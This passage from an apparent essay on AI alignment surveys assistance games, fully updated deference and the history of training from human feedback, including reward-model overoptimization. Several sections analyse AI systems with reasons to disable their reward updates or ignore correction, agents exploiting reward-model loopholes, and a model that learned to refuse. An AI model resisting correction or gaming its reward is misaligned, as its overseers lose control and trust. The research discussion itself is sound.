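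Shah has also compared continued learning with feedback control, the branch of engineering that covers thermostats and autopilots. He imagines programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without any sensors. In principle, someone could predict the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car, and calculate each turn of the wheel in advance, but in practice small errors would add up. A car that points one degree off course drifts about 17 metres sideways in a kilometre, but it never strays more than about 17 centimetres if it corrects itself every 10 metres. Control theorists can prove that some controllers with sensors reach their goal even if an adversary pushes them around with limited force, whereas nearly every plan made in advance would fail under some push.

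Shah compares a utility function that someone learns once and then maximizes forever to the car without sensors, because the function has to be right about situations nobody has foreseen. New information about what people want corresponds to the sensors. He notes two limits to the comparison. A driver going to Los Angeles knows the destination, but people don't fully know what they want from AI, so their feedback can be wrong. Also, a car has no reason to cover its cameras, but a system that updates its reward estimate while always maximizing the latest one has a reason to disable the updates, just as the delivery robot had a reason to avoid lunch.

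### Reading a person who may be teaching

An assisting robot still needs a model of how the human behaves. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) combined the game with ideas from cognitive science. The human acts partly to teach, and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave a faster way to solve such games. In a simulated kitchen, pairs that taught and learned this way achieved more than pairs in which the human acted as if alone and the robot used standard inverse reinforcement learning.

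*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example in which the simpler robot is impossible to correct. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B. At one point, a block at the side fits both shapes, while a block on top fits only B. The robot assumes that the person plays well and acts as if alone, so it expects someone who wants A to always place the block at the side, and someone who wants B to do so half the time, because both moves are equally good for B.

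Suppose the robot starts with a 30% probability for A. If it sees a block at the side, the probability rises to:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

This is still below one half, so the robot finishes B. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B. A person who wants A can do nothing to get it. The same is true whenever the robot starts with a probability of more than two thirds for B, and assuming that the person is even more rational doesn't help.

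A robot reasons differently if it expects to be taught. It assumes that someone who wanted B and knew the robot was watching would put the block on top, since nobody who wants A would do that. If the block is at the side, the robot therefore concludes that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a class of games where actions can separate the goals in this way, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies for the whole game. It also takes little computation.

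The drawback is that people may not be teaching. Someone who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot will place the block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have worried about this sensitivity, but reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the result, even when its model of people is inaccurate. The reply is right about people who know how the robot interprets them, but offers little to anyone else.

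### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Dewey's robot will give up 0.4 to be corrected because it assigns a 40% probability to home being wrong. The amount it will give up equals that probability, so it would give up only 0.05 if it were 95% confident in home, and nothing if it were certain.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into an objection to using uncertainty as a safety measure. The AI is supposed to let people shut it down because they know something about its true objective that it doesn't. But it will usually judge it better to observe people until it has learned whatever they can teach it, and then proceed without them. After that, their objections give it no new information.

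This would be harmless if the AI had learned the right objective. A robot that knows the user wants a parcel at home has no need to interrupt lunch. The danger is that the learning rule may be wrong. A machine that assumes from the start that dieters want the cakes they eat would become confident and wrong, and would treat their complaints as more noise. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, describes an AI built to serve human preferences that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to ask about the colour but not about the paperclips, because it is unsure only about the colour.

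The objection refutes the claim that uncertainty alone keeps a machine correctable forever. Researchers who hoped uncertainty would spare them from solving the first stage's inference problem must still solve it or find another reason for the machine to accept correction. But uncertainty can still help, because a machine that is really uncertain will accept correction for a while. Its designers can use that time to discover that its learning rule is wrong, provided they can still replace the rule.

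### From toy problems to Minecraft

Chan thinks assistance games were never widely taken up. By 2022 reinforcement learning from human feedback had become the standard method. It was much cruder than anything in the theory, since it had no human acting alongside the machine and did not explicitly account for people's uncertainty about what they want. In Chan's view, assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and were also not very fruitful as theory.

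Deep learning adds another difficulty. A designer can write Dewey's formula into a program that plans explicitly, but a trained network may do well in training without learning to track its uncertainty about people's wishes. The CoinRun agents similarly did well in training without learning what their designers intended.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence that assistance games can be solved at scale. Its game has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier studies had fewer than 20. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point. The researchers drew the plans from a collection of houses and set some aside for testing.

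They first fixed a model of the human. Shah and colleagues had shown in 2020 that this turns the game into a POMDP, so the researchers could train an assistant by reinforcement learning. With PPO, a standard algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because it wasn't given the plan and most of its early attempts were wrong and lost points. Even after several improvements, it contributed only about 7% of the house. One improvement rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the human from building in order to do the work itself.

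AssistanceZero, the paper's own algorithm, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which searches through possible sequences of moves. This search requires information about what will happen after each move and how good the result is, but an assistant has neither. AssistanceZero's network therefore uses the history of play to produce a choice of action, an estimate of how well the game will go, a prediction of the finished house and a prediction of the human's next action. The search uses the predictions in place of the missing information. In the same test, the new assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of times the simulated human placed or broke a block from 200 to 158.

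The quality of the assistant also depended on the model of the human. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people. After three minutes of building alone, real people had finished 25% of the house on average. A model trained purely to earn points had finished 79%, and one trained on all the sessions to imitate people had finished 9%, because its small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 26%, and this kind of model generally produced the best assistants. The researchers used it to compare their assistant with two others, which they trained in ways that resemble the training of current language models.

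| Assistant | Simulated human's actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 245 | None |
| Predicts what the human would do next | 240 | 2.3% |
| Same, then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra row. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that method doesn't fit the game easily. It is hard to judge,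 for instance, whether a single step to the left was helpful.

AssistanceZero keeps learning the goal while it works, because every action the person takes can change its prediction of the house they want. But its designers finished the model of the human, and the collection of houses from which it learned what people might want, before anyone used it. A house is also an unusually convenient goal, since a program can measure errors by counting the wrong blocks.

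Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models by treating messages as actions. One model would play a human with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and would gain less by fooling the simulated human, because the judgment would be based on the real task. Someone would still have to write the task descriptions, so the method would teach an assistant to find out which task a person has in mind, but not what people value beyond that task. Shallow Review's overview *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists AssistanceZero together with work on training language-model agents to empower people.

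### Guarantees for repeated games

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a proof of how well they perform. A human and an assistant play for T rounds. In each round, the human learns what they want this time and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. What the human wants can change from round to round, unlike in the original game. The two begin without a common language, so they have to work out what the human's actions mean while using those actions to get things done.

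The measure of success is called assistance regret:

regret = α · (total reward of the best pair of fixed policies in hindsight) − (total reward actually received)

The human's policy assigns an action to each possible want, and the assistant's policy determines how it responds to each human action. With only ten possible wants and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies, too many to try. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the problem has a form of diminishing returns for which good approximate methods exist. The human's algorithm computes the policies a central planner would choose for both players, follows the human's policy and seldom changes it, so that the assistant has time to adapt.

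They prove that with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, regret grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4). The bound on regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, halving each time the number of rounds grows about 16-fold. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best pair of policies would have earned. If the players share a random code from the start, regret grows no faster than about T^(1/2), and the bound per round halves each time the number of rounds grows fourfold. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

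This guarantee is for a pair of algorithms, one of which plays the human by simulating a central planner, and real people do not choose their actions that way. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, which is information that is hard to get when people can't easily judge the work. What the human wants in each of the T rounds must also be fixed before play begins. If it can depend on what happened in earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits to how well any assistant can learn to help.

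## Putting human feedback inside the training loop

In an assistance game, a person works alongside the machine, but in the training method that became standard, people only watch short clips of the machine's behaviour and say which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could train modern neural networks, and described its method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences.

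Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents for tasks that people can recognize but can't demonstrate or define. For example, it is hard to write a function of a robot's sensor readings that would reward it for scrambling an egg, and nobody can demonstrate the right movements for a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Reinforcement learning may also need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch and score. The researchers therefore had people judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and trained a reward model to predict their judgments of the rest.

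### Three processes at once

The system consists of a policy and a reward model, both neural networks, and three processes that run at the same time.

1. The policy acts in a game or simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
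3. The system refits the reward model to the comparisons it has collected.

In interleaved training, these processes run at the same time. The policy keeps training while people compare its clips, and it switches to the new version of the reward model whenever one is ready.

The people were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of the task and judged only what they saw in the clip. For Pong, a simple table-tennis game, they read that it is good to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and bad to let it past your own. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

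Christiano and colleagues also tried to choose useful comparisons for people to make. They trained several reward models on different random samples of the existing comparisons, then showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They trained the policy to maximize the average of the models' predicted rewards, regardless of how much those predictions differed.

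People compared more clips early in training than later. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. The rate of comparisons then fell to half its initial level after 2 million steps and to a quarter after 6 million. It never reached zero, because the reward model had to keep up with a policy that kept reaching new situations. In the Atari games, the reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 comparisons, so judgments of the agent's first attempts eventually dropped out.

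### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model scores each moment of behaviour, but people only choose between clips. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. If the model gives a total of 2 to a Pong clip in which the agent wins a point and 1 to a clip of an ordinary rally, it predicts that people will prefer the winning clip with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%.

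Training then penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person prefers the winning clip, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person prefers the rally, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The algorithm changes the network to minimize the sum of these penalties. If people chose winning clips over rallies nine times out of ten, the gap between the totals would grow from 1 to about ln 9, or 2.2.

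This is the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning with β set to 1, applied to judgments about the machine's behaviour instead of the person's own actions. It has some of the same ambiguity. Because the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every moment changes no prediction, so the researchers set the average reward to zero.

They also corrected the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this correction, the formula implies that people almost never choose the worse clip when the difference is large, but a tired contractor can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. With it, the prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%.

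With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of their time.

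### What remained of the two-stage picture

Training with human feedback still uses a separate objective. The abstract by Christiano and colleagues on the conference website describes an approach that "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it." The optimizer is also still general-purpose, since any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy on the predicted rewards. But the researchers took two precautions that a fixed objective would not require: they chose algorithms that cope well with a changing reward function, and on most of the robot tasks they encouraged extra exploration.

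Training with human feedback drops the other two assumptions. People make only the first batch of comparisons before the policy starts learning, and the reward model stays open to revision throughout training. This resembles the remedy of revising an incomplete objective at regular intervals, except that people revise it by comparing clips and never have to name what is missing.

At each moment, the policy still treats the latest reward model as correct, like the delivery robot that took a detour to avoid its user. But an agent playing Pong has no move that stops the system from showing its clips to people, so the same flaw does less harm.

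### Gathering every comparison at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested whether continuing feedback mattered by removing it. In one variant, the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, and the policy then maximized its predictions. This is very close to the learn-then-maximize picture. The comparisons were synthetic, made by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers used 700 comparisons for each robot task, averaging the results over five runs, and about 5,500 for each Atari game, averaging over three runs.

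The variant performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same volley could repeat forever. Christiano and colleagues explain that a policy encounters new situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong agent misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so its clips probably contained many examples of what to avoid and very few of what to aim for. The researchers concluded that human feedback should in general be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically."

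The result is suggestive, but the variant differed from the normal method both in preventing later correction and in restricting the reward model to examples of bad play. Someone who favours learning the objective first could reply that the designers should have collected better examples before they stopped. Answering that objection would require freezing a reward model that had already learned from both good and bad play.

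### Freezing a good reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues did this a year later in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine Atari games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q*bert and Seaquest. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert game tester, which helped in games where random play rarely scores. An annotator then compared 500 pairs of clips, which the system used to train its first reward model.

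After that, training ran for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, the annotator compared some clips from the new play, and the system then updated the reward model. The annotator was usually a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score, and it made up to 6,800 comparisons in total. With this method, agents beat pure imitation in seven games and outscored the human expert in Pong and Enduro.

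Each round is a small learn-then-maximize episode, because the reward model doesn't change until the round ends. At 15 steps per second, a round lasts a little under two hours of play, and the full run of 50 million steps lasts about 926 hours. Whether an objective counts as fixed therefore depends partly on how far the policy can move before the next revision.

To test a reward model that gets no more human data, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent should have had an advantage, because it had a fully trained reward model from its first step, while the original agent had to start with a crude one.

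The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. Ibarz and colleagues found that such exploitation persisted only when they froze the feedback. With continuing feedback, they sometimes saw the true score fall as the predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained errors, but the drops were temporary.

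### How a loophole opens and closes

A reward model can closely match the true score over a long stretch of play and still be wrong about exactly when a reward is due. Ibarz and colleagues found that this made some of their models exploitable. Suppose a model gives a reward when a character is about to touch a key, instead of when it picks the key up. In ordinary play the total is right, because the character picks up the key every time it approaches. But an agent can collect the reward repeatedly by walking up to the key, turning back and walking up again.

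Comparisons make such errors hard to avoid. The annotator judges clips of 25 steps, so a preference does not show which step made the preferred clip better, or how much better it was. Whether a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100, the recorded preference is the same. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, and the model learns little from comparing them. Even the full set of 6,800 comparisons covers at most 340,000 steps, or about 0.7% of the agent's experience.

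Continuing feedback closes a loophole after the agent has started to use it. When clips of the character hovering near the key appear in comparisons, the annotator prefers clips where something better happens, and the updated model assigns hovering a lower reward. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random, so rarer behaviour takes longer to correct. They collected an average of about 13 new comparisons per round. If the agent spends 1% of its time on a loophole, about 2% of pairs will include it, so the annotator will see it roughly once every four rounds. If the agent spends half its time on it, the annotator will see it in nine or ten comparisons per round.

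An agent thus has to misbehave fairly often before anyone corrects it. This is harmless in Atari, where a bad game ends and another begins, but it would be worse with a machine whose first use of a loophole could do lasting damage.

The experiment answers the objection about bad examples, since these reward models had learned from an agent's whole progress from beginner to skilled player. They also came from the most successful run, which should have favoured freezing. But the evidence is limited to games, mostly with synthetic comparisons and only three runs of the normal method for each game. Ibarz and colleagues reported a collapse in three of the nine games, the three they had added because exploration is especially difficult in them.

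Restarting the agent also matters because the reward model had learned from the old agent's history, and the new agent could reach situations that the old one never did. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if developers stopped collecting feedback late in training and continued with the same agent. It is a fairer test of the handover than continuing would be, since the new agent had no part in producing the reward model.

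### When people supply the comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues also ran their method with real annotators, whose continuing feedback did not prevent every failure. Results in most games were similar to those with synthetic comparisons, but in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong they were clearly worse. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile for the agent because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalized deaths, which the game's own score does not, and the agent became passive.

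Some of these problems arose because annotators accidentally mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. Others arose because well-meaning annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating something useless.

More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed the passive agent, because the reward model had learned what its annotators were rewarding. Feedback during training can bring a reward model closer to people's judgments of short clips, but if those judgments differ from what people want over a whole game, the feedback will keep reinforcing the difference. Mindermann and Armstrong's problem of telling people's goals from their mistakes remains, although annotators who see a whole game going wrong could at least change how they judge the clips.

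### Where the loop came from

Interactive training is older than the 2017 paper. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had a person watch a program play Tetris and signal approval or disapproval of its moves. The program learned to predict these signals and always made the move with the highest predicted approval. It did not plan ahead, because the trainer was supposed to have considered the long-term effects already. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines. Programs that learned without a human trainer eventually did far better, but they needed thousands of games. The best cleared more than 500,000 lines a game.

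Knox and Stone thought that people's approval changes during training, since trainers expect more as a learner improves, so they wanted a model that could change with each new signal. They had not tested this conjecture, as they acknowledged in a follow-up paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), which borrows the idea of shaping from animal training. Their reasons for involving people were practical. Robots wear out or crash if they have to learn everything by trial and error, and most people who know how to do a task can't write a program for it. They were also happy for the learning to end once the model was accurate, since the agent could then carry on without its trainer.

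A second line of work started with swarms of small robots. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, considered an expert who knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do. This expert can't write a reward function for one robot or demonstrate its behaviour, and simulating a large swarm is slow and inaccurate. In their method, a robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot then updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and uses it to find the next policy to demonstrate.

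The estimate gives a weight to each kind of situation the robot encounters, and a weight can rise early in training and fall later. A situation may look valuable because it leads to better behaviour than the expert has seen so far, then lose its value once the robot improves further. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) present a version in *APRIL* that chooses its demonstrations to need fewer rankings, and a couple of dozen were enough on two small test problems. They say outright that an accurate score is only a means to a good policy. Researchers with this aim have no reason to finish learning the objective before using it.

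Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning had already alternated between inference and optimization. But all of its human evidence came from the expert's original demonstrations, so later rounds of inference relied on the same data. Akrour and colleagues instead collected new human judgments of what the machine had just learned to do.

The short clips came from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They thought experts would find brief runs easier to compare than whole solutions, though they simulated the expert with a program in their tests. Their system estimated the expert's intended policy rather than a reward function, so feedback can continue throughout training without a separate objective. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, kept the objective separate from the search for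 a solution. Their system alternated between a component that estimated the user's utility function and one that searched for the best solution. They allowed for users who change their minds, and for several users who take turns giving feedback.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed the basic approach of the 2012 and 2014 papers by Akrour and colleagues and took their method of asking for preferences largely from Wilson and colleagues. They scaled the combined method up to deep neural networks. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short.

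The earlier researchers were mostly solving an engineering problem. *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the field as aiming to make reinforcement learning more widely applicable by avoiding hand-coded reward functions. A 2015 talk by Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, *Learning with the human in the loop*, gives missing specifications and under-specified goals as the motivation. None of this work depended on the argument that a powerful machine would be dangerous if people finalized its objective too early.

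Safety became an explicit motive in 2017. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom and Russell on the danger of machines whose objectives differ from ours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the method as a step towards people no longer having to write goal functions, since a slightly wrong goal could lead to dangerous behaviour. DeepMind (2017) gave much the same reason. But this is the old argument against hand-written objectives, and it supports learning an objective in advance just as well as learning it during training.

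The 2017 paper recommends continuing human feedback during training because, in its experiments, a reward model trained only on early play had produced Pong agents that never tried to win. The paper doesn't use Christiano's earlier delivery robot argument.

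## How often the loop turns in language-model training

Christiano and colleagues could keep asking for new judgments because people needed only a few seconds to compare two clips of Pong. Comparing two summaries takes longer, since the judge has to read the original article too. As researchers moved from games to language, they collected judgments in larger and less frequent batches and trained the policy for longer against each version of the reward model. This partly restored the two-stage order, because the objective stayed fixed until the next batch arrived.

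### From continuous feedback to batches

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the 2017 method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. People saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

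In the online version, the system trained a reward model before reinforcement learning began and retrained it 19 times during the run, each time on all the human judgments so far, including new ones about the current policy's outputs. In the offline version, people judged only the original model's outputs, and the reward model then stayed fixed.

This made almost no difference for the style tasks. With 5,000 judgments each, people chose the online version's text 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for descriptiveness. For summaries, with 60,000 judgments each, they chose the online version 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) Results varied considerably between training runs, and repeating the runs with human judges was expensive, so some of this gap may be noise.

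The online system was also hard to run. A bug in data collection, reward modelling or reinforcement learning broke the whole process. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's answers. The policy learned mostly to copy. It took whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and people still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The workers' feedback was causing the copying, so collecting more of it could not correct the problem. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers were checking mainly for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

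One proposed compromise was for developers to collect a batch of judgments, train the reward model, optimize the policy with the reward model frozen, and then collect another batch of judgments of the new policy's outputs.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed this plan to train models to summarize Reddit posts. They called it "offline", though they still collected judgments of newer policies between rounds of training. The slower schedule gave them time to train the labellers and answer their questions. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human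 summaries. The researchers had also switched to larger models and changed the algorithm, so the batches alone don't explain this result. But it suggests that careful judgments matter at least as much as frequent ones.

OpenAI then trained InstructGPT to follow instructions of all kinds, and of all these projects it came closest to learning an objective and then maximizing it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, which a model learned to imitate. Next, they ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt to train a reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning optimized the policy against that reward model. The paper notes that the last two steps "can be iterated continuously", but most of the comparisons were between outputs of models that had only learned to imitate the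 examples. Lambert says this recipe was the accepted one around the time of ChatGPT's release, and in his account the model was ready for users once reinforcement learning was done.

### Weekly rounds

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies roughly every week in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They had noticed that reward models were least reliable for the highest-scoring answers, probably because early models had produced few excellent answers for people to compare. So they trained the best policy they could, had people compare its answers, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. They showed people several versions of the policy at once, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied.

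They also ran a controlled test of two policies, each of which learned from about 44,000 comparisons under the same training settings. The first policy's comparisons were of answers mostly from early models. The second's were divided equally among answers from early models, early models whose best answers a reward model had selected, and the weekly policies. People clearly preferred the second policy, which is good evidence that it matters which models' answers people compare.

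Weekly updates could not make up for asking people the wrong question, however. To explore how the model might cause harm, Bai and colleagues had asked people to pick the more harmful of two answers. These comparisons taught the model what to avoid but included few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, so it learned to refuse. The Pong agents that never tried to score had a similar problem.

Meta also collected judgments weekly for its chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions and more than 1.4 million comparisons. To keep the reward model accurate, Meta gathered comparisons of the latest version's answers before training the next. For the first four versions, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt and then learned to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and became worse at writing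 rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

| Project | When the reward model changed | Whose outputs people compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues, online | 19 times during one run | The original model's, then the current policy's |
| Ziegler and colleagues, offline | Never after the start | The original model's |
| Stiennon and colleagues | After large batches | Current and earlier models', and human-written summaries |
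| InstructGPT | One main pass | Mostly those of models trained to imitate examples |
| Bai and colleagues | Roughly weekly | Early models', then those of several recent policies |
| *Llama 2* | As weekly batches arrived, over five versions | Mainly the latest version's |

### A penalty for drifting away

Between refreshes, a reward model is reliable only for text similar to the text it learned from. Developers therefore usually penalize the policy for moving away from the model it started as:

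R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The policy assigns the answer a probability of π(y | x), the starting model assigned it π₀(y | x), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty on an answer is larger the more the policy has raised its probability above the starting model's. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

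Suppose a model can give two answers to a question, a careless one with probability 90% and a careful one with probability 10%. The reward model scores them 0 and 1. Under the penalty, the best policy's probabilities are the starting probabilities multiplied by exp(r/λ) and rescaled to add up to 100%. If λ is 0.5, the careful answer's weight is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 and the careless answer's is 0.9, so the best policy gives the careful answer 45% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it gives the careful answer more than 99.9% of the time, and without a penalty it always does.

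The penalty therefore weakens the second stage of the learn-then-maximize design. When λ is 0.5, even a perfect optimizer would give the lower-scoring answer more than half the time. This produces worse answers if the reward model is right, but limits the damage if it is wrong.

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from always giving the same kind of answer and from writing text unlike anything the reward model was trained on. In the 2019 style tasks, people judged only the style, and the penalty, rather than the reward model, kept the text coherent and on topic.

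### When more optimization makes things worse

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a policy can safely move from its starting point. They trained several policies against an early reward model, with penalties of different strengths for moving away, and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with a little optimization but got worse with more, and eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to the summaries that people liked least.

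Measuring this effect precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized against a small model and checked the results with the gold one.

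They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of n answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to data, and this β is unrelated to the one in the noisy-choice model. Roughly, α measures how much the true reward improves at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model becomes misleading.

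For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the true reward is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching this distance takes about 1,400 answers per question.

| Answers per question | Distance d | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
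| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. With these constants, a developer would have to sample about 200 billion answers per question to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

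For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The two peaks are hard to compare because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement.

Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimized answers leave the range of the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model would not alone explain the decline. If the errors were independent noise, and both they and the true rewards were normally distributed, selecting for a high score would still raise the true reward, though by less than the score increased.

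Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. The drift penalty let the policy reach a higher reward-model score for the same KL divergence, but the true reward was no better than with stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Another limitation is that the gold model is right by definition, whereas real people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good. The experiment therefore measures how far a reward model departs from its judges, but not how far the judges depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

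Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(log M, K)

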